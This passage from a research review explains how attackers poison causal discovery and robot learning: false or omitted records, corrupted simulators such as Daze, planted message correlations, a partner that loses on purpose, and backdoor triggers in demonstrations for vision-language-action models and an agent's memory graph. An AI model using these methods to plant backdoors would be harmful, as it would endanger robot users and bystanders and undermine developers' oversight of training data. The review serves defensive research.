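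A few false records can be enough to create a false link because some combinations of values are rare. To test whether two variables are linked, the software compares the number of records with each combination of values, O, with the number expected if the variables were independent, E. It then adds up (O − E)²/E over all combinations. For two yes/no variables, a total above 3.84 counts as a link at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose a lamp is on in 100 of 10,000 trials, a gate jams in 100, and both happen together once, exactly as chance predicts. Adding three false records of a jam with the lamp on raises the total from 0 to about 8.3. If the lamp and the jam had each occurred in half the trials, the same three records would have barely changed the total.

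The kind of false record mattered just as much in the experiments. Linking breathlessness to smoking took 74 false records of breathless smokers, but 1,701 of people who neither smoked nor were breathless.

Most of these attacks aimed only to invalidate the graph. In a targeted attack, the researchers wanted the graph to show that smoking causes breathlessness but not lung cancer. Starting with data on 10,000 patients, they altered 114 records to remove the link between smoking and lung cancer, and added 74 to create one between smoking and breathlessness.

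There is stronger evidence that poisoning can change which variables are linked than that it can control the direction of causes. PC had not recovered the true network before the attack. Its arrows ran from breathlessness through bronchitis to smoking, the reverse of the original, and the software chooses directions at random where the data don't determine them. In the targeted attack, the researchers describe the new arrow as running from breathlessness to smoking, the opposite of what they had wanted. The tests also used only simulated patients and an attacker who knew the algorithm and the clean data.

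### A detector with two layers

The 2019 paper also proposes a defence for an engineer who has some trusted records and receives new ones from outside. The first layer runs PC on the old and new records together. If the graph changes, the whole batch goes to a separate check.

An attacker can get around this by spreading the false records over several batches. The researchers started with 12,000 trusted records and added four batches of 2,000. The attacks needed no more false records than before. In three of the six attacks, the graph changed only when the last batch was added, and that batch contained no false records, so the first layer would have flagged clean data.

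The second layer therefore examines each record separately, using the model learned from the trusted data:

conflict = log [ P(v₁) × … × P(vₙ) / P(v₁, …, vₙ) ]

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values in the record. A positive result means that the values occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose the gate opens in half of all trials, and the bell rings in 90 per cent of trials when the gate is open and 10 per cent when it is closed. The probability of an open gate and a silent bell is 0.05, but it would be 0.25 if the two were independent. The conflict is log 5, and the detector sets the record aside.

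The researchers report that the two layers together caught both the sudden and the gradual attacks. The formula has two weaknesses. In the bell example, it would also flag 10 per cent of genuine records, because the bell fails or rings by mistake that often. And if the trusted graph does not link a lamp to anything else, P(lamp) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. False records about the lamp then cannot raise the conflict, even though the attacker may want to create a false link between the lamp and the gate.

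The researchers also acknowledge that they still need a way to tell an attack from a real change in the world, or from trusted data that were never representative. Real changes are routine for a robot that moves to a new site. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat (2024) instead track how strongly the data support each link as new records arrive. They tested this on the same eight-variable network and assumed at most 5 per cent of the records were false.

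### Misleading with true records

Sensors can sign their readings cryptographically, which makes false or altered records easy to reject. A signature does not show whether someone has withheld other records.

Suppose a robot flips a coin in each of 100 trials to decide whether to turn on a lamp, and the lamp has no effect on a gate. The log contains 25 trials with each combination of lamp on or off and gate open or shut. An attacker who controls the log deletes 20 trials with the lamp on and the gate shut, and 20 with the lamp off and the gate open.

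| | Gate open | Gate shut | Chance of "open" in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, full log | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Lamp off, full log | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Lamp on, after deletion | 25 | 5 | 25/30 = 0.83 |
| Lamp off, after deletion | 5 | 25 | 5/30 = 0.17 |

Every remaining record is true, and the robot did choose the lamp's state at random, but randomizing the trials does not protect the log. With the same rewards as in the earlier gate examples, a robot that believes the figure of 0.83 expects 0.33 points from lighting the lamp and driving, while the true expected value is still −1.

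The attacker could stop after deleting only 15 of the trials with the lamp on and the gate shut, which pushes the test total to 3.90, enough for PC to draw a link. An attacker who could only add records of an open gate with the lamp on would need 27. More generally, *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves that if a learner can learn a class of probability distributions from clean samples, some learner can still learn it when an attacker adds samples, but not always when the attacker removes them.

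Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, turned omission into a systematic attack. Their attacker holds the complete, genuine data and can hide single entries as well as whole records. The victim assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on values that are visible. The attacker first picks a false model close to the true one, then keeps each record with a probability proportional to

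(probability of its values in the false model) / (probability in the true model)

In the lamp example, this rule keeps every trial in two combinations and a fifth of the trials in the other two, which on average gives the table above. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the false model is then among those that fit best. For limited data, they trained a neural network to choose which entries to hide, rewarding it for leading a simulated victim to the false model while hiding few entries.

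Their experiments removed a true link instead of adding a false one. Some victims used MissDAG or MissPC, which are designed for incomplete data. Others filled each gap with the column's average and then ran PC or NOTEARS, a method that searches for the graph with the best numerical fit. For comparison, the researchers also hid the same amount of data at random.

| Data | Entries hidden | Victim's method | Link removed, chosen omissions | Link removed, random omissions |
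|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 1,000 simulated records | 27% | All four | 100% | 0% |
| 6 variables, 50,000 simulated records | 23% | MissDAG | 100% | 0–100% |
| | | MissPC | 5% | 0% |
| | | Averages, then NOTEARS | 60% | 0% |
| | | Averages, then PC | 0% | 0% |
| 11 variables, 853 real measurements from cells | 14% | MissDAG | 70–95% | 15–50% |
| | | MissPC | 100% | 100% |
| | | Averages, then NOTEARS | 100% | 45% |
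| | | Averages, then PC | 100% | 65% |

The ranges for MissDAG reflect different starting values. In the six-variable test, the attacker only weakened the link to just below the threshold under which NOTEARS ignores links, and PC's more sensitive tests still found it. The perfect score against MissPC on the cell data doesn't show that the attack works, since random gaps removed the link just as often. The attack targeted a link that NOTEARS had found in the complete data, but PC may never have found it.

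Hiding a strong causal link by deleting trials can require removing much of the log. Suppose a wire links a lamp to a gate, and the gate opens in 45 of 50 trials with the lamp on and 5 of 50 with it off. An attacker can delete 44 of the trials in which the lamp was off and the gate stayed shut. The gate then appears to open at similar rates with the lamp on (45 of 50, or 0.90) and off (5 of 6, or 0.83), but almost half the log is gone.

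Later work suggests that ordinary checks would miss omissions. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) attacked statistical models that predict an outcome rather than causal graphs. In one example, they hid one of two inputs in 8.4 per cent of the records. In the resulting model, that input had no significant effect, yet accuracy fell only from 83.6 to 83.1 per cent. Defences that look for harmful training records did not stop these attacks.

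Engineers can at least measure how fragile a conclusion is. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (2025) examines how many records someone would have to remove to bring an estimated effect into a chosen range. In *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, Kim (2026) calculates how far an attacker could shift an estimate by adding a given number of plausible records.

### Changing the units or adding noise

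Some algorithms are vulnerable to changes that leave every correlation intact. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) shows that an attacker can influence the graph NOTEARS returns by changing only the variance of the variables, as happens when someone changes a sensor's units or gain.

A two-variable example shows why. NOTEARS searches for the graph whose equations leave the smallest total squared error. Suppose X causes Y, with Y = X + noise, and X and the noise each have a variance of 1. The true graph, X → Y, leaves an error of 1 for X and 1 for Y, for a total of 2. The false graph, Y → X, leaves 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, for a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS favors the true graph. Doubling every reading of X changes the totals to 4 + 1 = 5 for the true graph and 2 + 2 = 4 for the false one, so NOTEARS favors the false graph instead. Tests based on correlation, which PC often uses, would give the same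 results before and after the doubling.

PC has trouble with noise instead. If a timer influences both a lamp and a gate, PC removes the link between lamp and gate by holding the timer fixed. If the timer reading is noisy, PC can hold the timer only roughly fixed, so some correlation between lamp and gate remains. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) measured this effect in 50 simulated networks. When the noise was as strong as the signal, about 27 per cent of the links reported by a standard version of PC were false. A corrected version cut this to 2.5 per cent but found only 79 per cent of the true links, down from 92. The noise was not part of an attack, but the results suggest that an attacker could create a false link by degrading the right sensor, without matching the noise to any other signal.

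### What happens when the learner can act

A robot can supplement its recorded observations with interventions. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that interventions should take precedence over independence tests, partly because opposing effects can cancel out. For example, a car's cruise control opens the throttle on a hill to keep the speed constant. The recorded speed then looks unrelated to the throttle, so the PC algorithm may remove a real link that setting the throttle by hand would reveal.

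Algorithms that learn from interventions rely on labels recording which variable someone set in each trial, and those labels can be wrong. *PACER* (2026) tested an algorithm of this kind with up to half of the labels wrong and found almost no loss of accuracy. Those errors were random, to imitate imprecise biological experiments, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to change. In the full log of 100 trials, an attacker could relabel 10 "lamp on, gate shut" trials as "lamp off" and 10 "lamp off, gate open" trials as "lamp on". These changes affect only a fifth of the labels but would make the probability of an open gate appear to be 0.7 with the lamp on and 0.3 with it off, when both should be 0.5.

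Some researchers give robots and other agents explicit causal graphs. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes an agent that intervenes in its environment to learn a causal graph for its world model. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a graph into a policy that imitates demonstrations. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) has a robot keep a range of possible graphs instead of one. Keeping several graphs should help when the records are few or ambiguous. It would help less against a long run of consistent false records, because each one would make the false graph look more certain.

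Detecting tampering in such graphs would be hard because they can look wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) ran causal discovery on data from real robots and vehicles. For one drive, the graph had an arrow from the car's pitching motion to the speed of its front right wheel. If an engineer found that arrow after a suspected attack, it would be weak evidence of tampering.

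The closest attack on a system that acts targets a software agent. In *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), an attacker plants a fabricated chain of causes in the graph that an AI agent uses as its memory. The fabricated chain has the same length and outcome as the genuine one, so measures of the graph's shape cannot distinguish them. Repeating its entries gives the fabricated chain more weight.

Most robots store no causal graph, so the small numbers of records in the Chest Clinic tests do not apply to them directly. The PC algorithm either draws a link or does not, and a few records can change that decision. In the lamp and gate example, three false records created a link, but they raised the rate of jams when the lamp was on only from 1 to 3.9 per cent. A robot whose world model learned these probabilities would hardly change its plans.

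Rare events remain a weak point for any learner that estimates probabilities. For example, a robot may have recorded only five trials with a certain lamp on, none of which ended in a collision. Adding five false trials that end in collisions raises its estimate of the collision rate with the lamp on from 0 to 50 per cent, however many trials it has recorded with the lamp off.

Removing records may be the attack that transfers best to robots, because it needs neither a causal graph nor a significance test. A robot that updates its policy on board after each trial gives an attacker little chance to remove records before it learns from them. An attacker has more opportunity when a fleet sends its logs to a central learner. Gaps in those logs may not arouse suspicion, since some fleets imitate only their successful runs and their engineers already expect most failures to be missing.

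## Experiments that alter the training environment or simulator

An attacker who controls a robot's training environment can teach it a relation that fails elsewhere, even if the robot logs every trial correctly and no one alters the records. This happened when the attacker's wire connected the lamp to the gate. For small environments, theorems give conditions under which such an attacker can make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. Researchers have since tested such attacks on neural networks in simulators and, in two studies, run the resulting policies on real robots.

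### Hills, wind and irrelevant messages

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, attacked an agent that was learning to cross a hilly grid. The agent lost 1 point per step, so quicker routes scored higher. Its chance of moving from one cell to the next depended on their relative heights. At regular intervals the attacker, also a learning agent, examined the victim's current policy and changed the heights before the victim resumed learning. A penalty discouraged large changes.

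By the end of training, the victim took the attacker's chosen action in 95 per cent of the targeted cells. Two versions of an attack that altered rewards rather than the landscape reached 85 and 40 per cent. An attacker trained on one learning algorithm could also mislead victims that used another. Xu, Wang and colleagues explain that the landscape determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how quickly the victim finds it.

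That attacker had to know how the landscape responded to the victim's actions. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed this requirement. They mention gravity and friction as possible targets, but their experiments changed the height of the terrain and the wind in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The attacker observed the flights and adjusted the wind after every 80 flights. Its goal was to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps instead of landing. This took two rounds of the attack with one learning algorithm, three with another and ten with a third. Victims that used the first two algorithms also followed the attacker's flight path in tests with the natural wind.

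Both studies altered a mechanism but measured only the agents' behaviour. A spacecraft that hovers may have learned that descending does not work, or it may have learned only a pattern of engine firings. In the second study, even the measure of behaviour was indirect. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the attacker's own neural network scored a flight as more than 90 per cent similar to the target flight.

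An attacker may not need to change the physics at all. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, let the attacker do no more than add a message to each observation. The message m is a fixed function of the true state s, which the victim can still see in full. It has no influence on the next state s′, whatever the action a:

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a) for any two messages m and m′

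The rewards do not depend on the message either. Like the lamp beside the gate, it accompanies certain situations without causing anything, so this is a planted correlation.

Lu, Willi and colleagues prove that such messages cannot affect a learner that keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message, if the entries start out the same for every message. Suppose a lamp is on whenever a gate is open and off whenever it is shut. The learner sees only "open, lamp on" and "shut, lamp off". If the attacker reverses the lamp, the learner sees "open, lamp off" and "shut, lamp on" and learns the same responses. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so what it learns in one state changes what it does in others, and an attacker can exploit this with a well-chosen message.

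Finding such messages took a great deal of computing. For a task in which a cart balances a pole, the researchers trained 8,192 victims from scratch, adjusted the message rule and repeated this 1,024 times, for about 8.4 million victims in total. The harmful messages made new victims learn much worse than random or blank messages did, while messages chosen to help made them learn faster. The attacker needs a copy of the task and of a similar training method to practise on, but does not need to see the victim's parameters or actions during the attack.

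In another experiment, the attacker sent the victim one set of messages during training and a different set afterwards to steer it. The attacker could move the cart to a chosen position, hold a pendulum at a chosen angle or make a robot arm reach for the wrong point, almost as well as an agent trained directly for those goals. The researchers also held the pendulum's state fixed and varied only the message. The victim's action changed much more than the actions of victims trained with random messages, and ten separately trained victims reacted in nearly the same way. Since only the message varied, this shows that the message controlled the action, but not that the victims expected it to change anything in the world.

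### A simulator that takes away control

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, the attack that comes closest to teaching an agent a false rule of cause and effect. The attacker develops and releases a robot simulator. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own program calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know the user's task. Many older backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning read or changed the rewards. Daze instead relies on the fact that acting at random goes badly in almost any task.

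The corrupted simulator works as follows:

1. Most of the time it behaves normally. After a small share of steps, 0.3 or 1 per cent in the main experiments, it adds a trigger to the observation that it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator does not carry the action out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent continues as if nothing had happened.
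3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices and carries out random actions for several steps. It marks the observations during this time, for example by adding noise to them.

The number of random steps equals a strength setting multiplied by the distance between the agent's action and the target action. Rathbun and colleagues mostly used a strength of 8. In a video game, an action either matches the target or doesn't, so any wrong action leads to eight random steps. For a robot whose motor commands run from −1 to 1, with a target of −1, a command of 0 leads to eight random steps and a command of 1 leads to sixteen.

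Suppose a step under the agent's control earns 1 point on average and a random step earns 0.2. Over the eight steps that begin with the trigger, an agent that takes the target action earns about 7 points, because only the first step is wasted. An agent that takes any other action gets eight random steps and earns 1.6. The real gap may be larger, since those random steps can leave a robot lying on the floor.

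This attack alters a mechanism in the simulator by breaking the connection between the action the agent chooses and the action that takes place. Gravity, friction and the rest of the simulated physics stay the same. Two causal claims are then true inside the simulator: after a trigger, the target action does no harm, and any other action leads to a loss of control. Even an agent that chose its actions at random would find both to be true. Both are false in deployment, because the robot carries out the target action and keeps control whatever it does. If the target action is "accelerate", the agent has chosen to accelerate after the trigger many times in training and never hit anything as a result, because the simulator kept it from moving.

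### What Daze guarantees

Rathbun and colleagues prove that the attack works if random behaviour is never part of the best policy. Their assumption uses two standard quantities. V(s) is the policy's value, or total expected reward, from state s. Q(s, a) is the value if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. They call a policy reasonable if, in every state,

V(s) > the average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

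Following the policy must always be better than taking one random action and then returning to it. The assumption is that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy earns more reward from every state.

Two theorems describe the best policy for the corrupted simulator. It takes the target action whenever the trigger is present, and it is also the best policy for the user's real task whenever the trigger is absent. The second result follows almost directly from the first, because an agent that always takes the target action never loses control, so for that agent the corrupted simulator is the same as an honest one.

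The assumption fails where all actions are equally good, such as at a fork between two routes of the same length. The researchers argue that Daze should usually work there too, because the random actions continue past the fork to places where they do harm. A more important limit is that the theorems describe the best policy, which a neural network may not reach in training. They also require that the triggered observations never occur in normal operation. Otherwise, the correct response to the same observation would sometimes be the target action and sometimes ordinary behaviour.

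### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Atari games and three tasks from the robot simulator MuJoCo. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agents made a two-legged cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and an arm reach for a point. The attacker wanted every motor command in these tasks to be −1, which made the robots fall over or stop. A response counted as a success if every command was within 0.2 of that target. The rewards in the table come from runs without the trigger.

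| Task | Target action | Attack success rate | Reward after Daze | Reward without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | All commands −1 | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | All commands −1 | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | All commands −1 | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | Move right | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | Move down | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
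| Breakout | Do nothing | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

In most tasks, the difference in reward was smaller than the ordinary spread of results, so a user who checked only the reward would have had little reason for suspicion. However, the triggers were easy for the agents to recognise. In MuJoCo the trigger was an extra number in the observation, and in the games it was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. The results show that the agents learned the response, but not that they could have recognised a realistic object.

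For comparison, the researchers ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets, two older attacks that change the agent's rewards. Neither exceeded 65.5 per cent in MuJoCo, although SleeperNets reached 100 per cent in all four games. Both attacks were originally for tasks with a fixed list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues made their own versions for continuous motor commands. A better adaptation might have narrowed the gap.

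In a further test with the hopping robot, the researchers varied only the strength of the punishment, keeping the trigger, its frequency of 1 per cent and the target action the same. The success rate rose from 40 per cent at a strength of 1 to 70 at 4, 92 at 8 and 96 at 16. This suggests that the agents were responding to what happened after a wrong action, and not just to the trigger's presence. At a strength of 8, raising the trigger's frequency to 2 per cent lowered the success rate from 92 to 86 per cent.

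Daze also worked with other learning algorithms. With TD3, its success rate was 99.5 to 100 per cent on the three MuJoCo tasks. With DQN, it was about 96 per cent in Q*bert but only 74 per cent in Breakout, where a higher trigger frequency raised it to 90 per cent. TD3 estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the next state. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that this made the attack more effective, because a wrong action leads immediately to a marked state, to which the algorithm has learned to assign a low value.

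### From the simulator to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then built two simulated tasks to match a real room. In the first, a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot2, had to wait at an intersection until another one had crossed. In the second, a larger Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. Both agents saw only depth images, which record how far away things are. The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the robot. During training, the simulator varied the object's position and size so that the agent would also recognise a real one.

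In simulation, the TurtleBot2 accelerated at the trigger in 92.3 per cent of cases, and the Fetch accelerated while turning left in 93.2 per cent. Without the trigger, their rewards were 5 and 11 per cent lower than those of agents trained in an unaltered simulator. SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze at the intersection, at 99.8 per cent, but without the trigger its agents earned a third less reward than unattacked ones, a drop that would be much easier to notice.

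For the physical tests, the researchers cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. Without the foam, the TurtleBot2 waited and crossed safely. In one run with the foam, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Plots of the robots' speeds show the same change. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy had caused harmful behaviour in a real robot. They report no success rate for the physical runs, and the percentages above don't measure how reliably the foam worked.

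The attacker must get the user to train in the corrupted simulator and must later place the trigger where the robot will see it. Engineers often add noise to a simulator's images and actions to prepare a policy for the real world, so the user could mistake the attack's random steps for that noise.

### Patches on the floor

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator, then tested each one on a physical robot and measured success there. The robot, a TurtleBot3 with a camera and a LiDAR, had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop when it saw the patch, all ordinary commands within its speed limits.

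They compared their method with three older attacks, using two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. For each algorithm, the first column of figures in the table gives the share of trials without a patch in which the robot reached the goal, and the second gives the share of trials with a patch in which it did what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | PPO: goal reached | PPO: attack success | TRPO: goal reached | TRPO: attack success |
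|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied floor patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older attacks to the LiDAR. The attacker controls what the camera records but not the distances that the LiDAR measures, which change with every approach. The policy therefore receives the same patch with many different LiDAR readings, and a response it learned for one combination may not appear for another. To address this, they train the policy on many versions of the patch, which a second neural network generates to suit each camera image. They also insert patches only at the 5 per cent of training steps that most influence the policy.

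When the researchers replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, success under PPO fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent. It fell to 56.7 per cent without random changes to the patch's size and brightness, and to 51.6 per cent when they chose the training steps at random. Variety in the patches clearly matters, but the evidence that LiDAR is the reason is weaker, because a varied patch should also help with changes in lighting and viewing angle. A test on a robot with only a camera could have separated the two explanations.

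The attack also requires more access than the researchers' threat model suggests. Their attacker can only insert patches into a small part of the training images and cannot touch the rewards. But their training procedure adds a step that pushes the policy directly towards the target command whenever a patch is present, and the network that generates the patches learns from the policy's responses. In practice, the attacker must control the training program and have white-box access to the policy.

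The method comes closest to a planted correlation, since the patch appears together with a command and the simulated world responds to actions as before. But the robot never experiences a false consequence, because turning left at a patch brings no benefit, even in training. The policy turns left because the attacker's program adjusted it to do so, and the experiment measured only whether it turned left. Only one of the two studies with real robots therefore taught a false rule, and only the other reports physical success rates.

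### A training partner that loses on purpose

A learner's environment also includes other agents. Developers often download trained agents for their own agents to practise against, and Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) turned such a practice partner into an attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse*. The attacker needs no access to the victim's observations, rewards or parameters. It observes the game as any player would and influences the victim only through legal moves.

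Most of the time, the partner plays to win. Occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. It then uses a small network to infer the victim's moves with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. If the victim responds by also doing nothing for four steps, the partner starts to lose deliberately. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. Once it has given away enough points, it goes back to playing to win. If the victim responds in any other way, the partner keeps playing as normal.

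This attack, like Daze, alters a causal mechanism. During training, standing still after the partner pauses really does cause the victim to score. The victim later applies what it learned about that partner to other players, so an opponent who knows about the backdoor can pause, wait for the victim to freeze and then attack.

The researchers gave the partner a 3 per cent chance of starting a pause at each step of normal play, and they describe this as corrupting 3 per cent of the data. But each pause lasts four steps, so pauses could take up as much as a tenth of the game. After training, the partner paused at random moments, and the table gives the share of these pauses that made the victim freeze.

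| Game | Learning algorithm | Network that sees the last ten frames | Network with longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | PPO | 35.0% | 91.3% |
| Boxing | DQN | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | PPO | 67.3% | 83.2% |
| Surround | DQN | 53.4% | 84.4% |
| Pong | PPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| Pong | DQN | 31.4% | 39.0% |

The peak of 91.3 per cent is far from typical, since half of the twelve victims froze less than half the time. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every case. Liu, Cullen and colleagues explain that the reward arrives some time after the victim freezes, so a network that can link distant events learns the connection more easily. They also found the attack more effective in games such as Boxing, where each player's success depends heavily on what the other does.

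The damage grew as the opponent used the trigger more often. The most vulnerable Boxing victim scored 82.6 points against an opponent that never paused, 75.1 when pauses took up 5 per cent of the steps and 13.1 when they took up 30 per cent. The pauses alone did not cause the drop, since a Pong victim that had trained with an honest partner scored slightly higher against an opponent that paused often, with 19.4 points instead of 18.9.

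The same Pong experiment casts some doubt on how well hidden the attack is. After training with the malicious partner at the 3 per cent setting, the victim scored 15.3 points against an opponent that did not pause, about a fifth less than the victim trained with the honest partner. At 1 per cent, its score was almost normal, but pauses still made it freeze a third of the time. The attacker also has to include code with the partner's neural network so that the partner can keep track of its score and switch between ways of playing. Someone who inspected the download might notice this extra code.

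The backdoor was hard to remove with further training. After 128,000 more steps against normal players, the success rate in one test fell only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent. This is probably because normal players rarely stand still for four steps in a row, so the victim seldom had the chance to learn that freezing was no longer rewarded. All these victims were game players or simple simulated agents. A robot car that learned to drive among simulated cars from an outside supplier would be vulnerable to the same attack, but nobody has tested this.

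### Did the agents learn a rule or a reflex?

None of these studies examined the agents' expectations, and success rates cannot show whether an agent that accelerates at a foam cross expects to lose control if it does anything else. The effect of stronger punishment in Daze and the advantage of longer memory in the game experiments both suggest that the victims learned from consequences, but a policy can do that during training and keep only the resulting habit.

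Experimenters could easily have tested the attacked DQN and TD3 agents directly, because both algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They could show a trained agent the same scene with and without the trigger and compare the estimates. If the agent had learned the simulator's false rule, the estimates for every action except the target would drop when the trigger appeared. The experimenters could then carry out each action in an unmanipulated simulator and compare the estimates with the rewards that followed. This test would not have worked on the robots at the intersection and the table, because they used PPO, which estimates the value of situations, not of individual actions.

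## Experiments that poison the records a robot learns from

An attacker who can't access a robot's simulator or training site may still be able to alter the recordings it learns from, because developers often train robots on demonstrations from public collections or outside operators. Researchers have used altered demonstrations mainly to create backdoors, which leave a robot working normally until a chosen cue appears. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs), reports that all previously published VLA backdoors relied on poisoned data.

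Behaviour cloning trains a policy to assign a high probability to each recorded action, given what the robot observed at the time. Suppose an engineer has 198 genuine demonstrations in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. An attacker adds two in which the table also holds a blue cup and the arm puts the cup on the plate. Although these two make up only 1 per cent of the demonstrations, they are the only ones with a blue cup, so the policy that best fits the data moves the cup whenever one is present and the bowl otherwise.

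Rarity does affect whether training finds that policy. Training usually minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. If each demonstration is a single choice between bowl and cup, a policy that ignores the cue can do no better than choose the cup 1 per cent of the time. Its average error is then

−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.056

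A policy that uses the cue can reduce this error to zero. If a tenth of the demonstrations were false, ignoring the cue would give an error of 0.325, so learning the cue would reduce the error by about six times as much.

### Correct actions with a planted cue

The experiment closest to the example of the lamp beside the gate comes from *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded a trained program driving in a simple racing game, then pasted a red square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of some of the images in which the program accelerated. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes what a recording shows but not the actions recorded in it. The researchers then trained new policies on the altered recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning.

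They marked 5 per cent of the acceleration images, or 2.31 per cent of all images. Policies trained on these recordings accelerated in 96 per cent of test images with the patch, compared with 31 per cent for policies trained on unaltered recordings. Without the patch, they drove about as well as the policies trained on unaltered recordings, with an average reward of 839 compared with 841. A less conspicuous patch of fixed random noise made them accelerate in 80 per cent of cases. This patch had to be added to 20 to 25 per cent of the acceleration images to control the policies almost perfectly.

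These figures imply that the driver accelerated in about 46 per cent of the recorded images. In the poisoned recordings, P(accelerate | patch) is 1 and P(accelerate | no patch) is about 0.45. But the driver never saw the patch, so if it had been pasted into images at random, P(accelerate | do(patch)) would have been about 0.46. The attack therefore plants a correlation between the patch and the outcome, which here is the driver's action.

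A policy could have predicted the driver's actions in the marked images from the road alone, since the driver had accelerated there for ordinary reasons. But no recording showed the patch at a bend where the driver turned or braked, so a policy could also fit the data by accelerating whenever the patch appeared. When the patch appeared where the road required turning or braking, the trained networks mostly accelerated.

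The policy drove well without the patch until the researchers had marked 70 to 80 per cent of the acceleration images, and its driving collapsed when they marked all of them. Kalra and colleagues suspect unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the patch then perfectly predicted acceleration, so a policy that relied on it would not accelerate on an unmarked road. The car that brakes only when its own brake light is already on fails in the same way.

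The damage also depended on timing. Patching 100 images per run at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. When the attacker instead patched images at moments when the policy was almost certain to choose an action other than accelerating, the average reward fell to about −4,700, though results varied widely between runs. The attacker added the patch to the images digitally, so the experiment did not test a physical cue.

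### Objects that redirect a robot arm

Most attacks on robot arms alter the recorded actions as well as the scene. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 1 per cent of the demonstrations to train VLAs to pick up an added object, such as a cup, and put it on a plate regardless of the instruction. When the object was present in simulation, four VLAs completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2 per cent of episodes. The better of two older attacks achieved 15.5 per cent with the same amount of poisoned data.

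Someone selling demonstrations could not achieve this with false recordings alone, because the method requires white-box access and control of training. The researchers first adjusted the object's surface pattern, size and position to draw the unmodified VLA's attention and favour the target actions. They then trained two separate sets of adjustments to the VLA, one on the clean demonstrations and one on the altered ones, so that the more numerous clean demonstrations would interfere less with what the VLA learned from the altered ones.

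In a test with one model and one group of tasks, the full method succeeded in 86.4 per cent of episodes. The rate was 20.4 per cent with the original object and 68.8 per cent with the redesigned object but only one set of adjustments, so the design of the cue mattered more than the special training.

In the two settings that Huang and colleagues examined stage by stage, the older attacks nearly always got the VLA to reach for the object, but often failed to get it to carry the object to the plate and put it down. Poisoning one per cent of the data was enough to tie the cue to the start of a movement, but not to teach the whole sequence reliably.

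The researchers also trained a real arm on four tasks, with 200 clean and 2 altered demonstrations for each. When a blue cup was in the scene, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an arm trained only on clean data.

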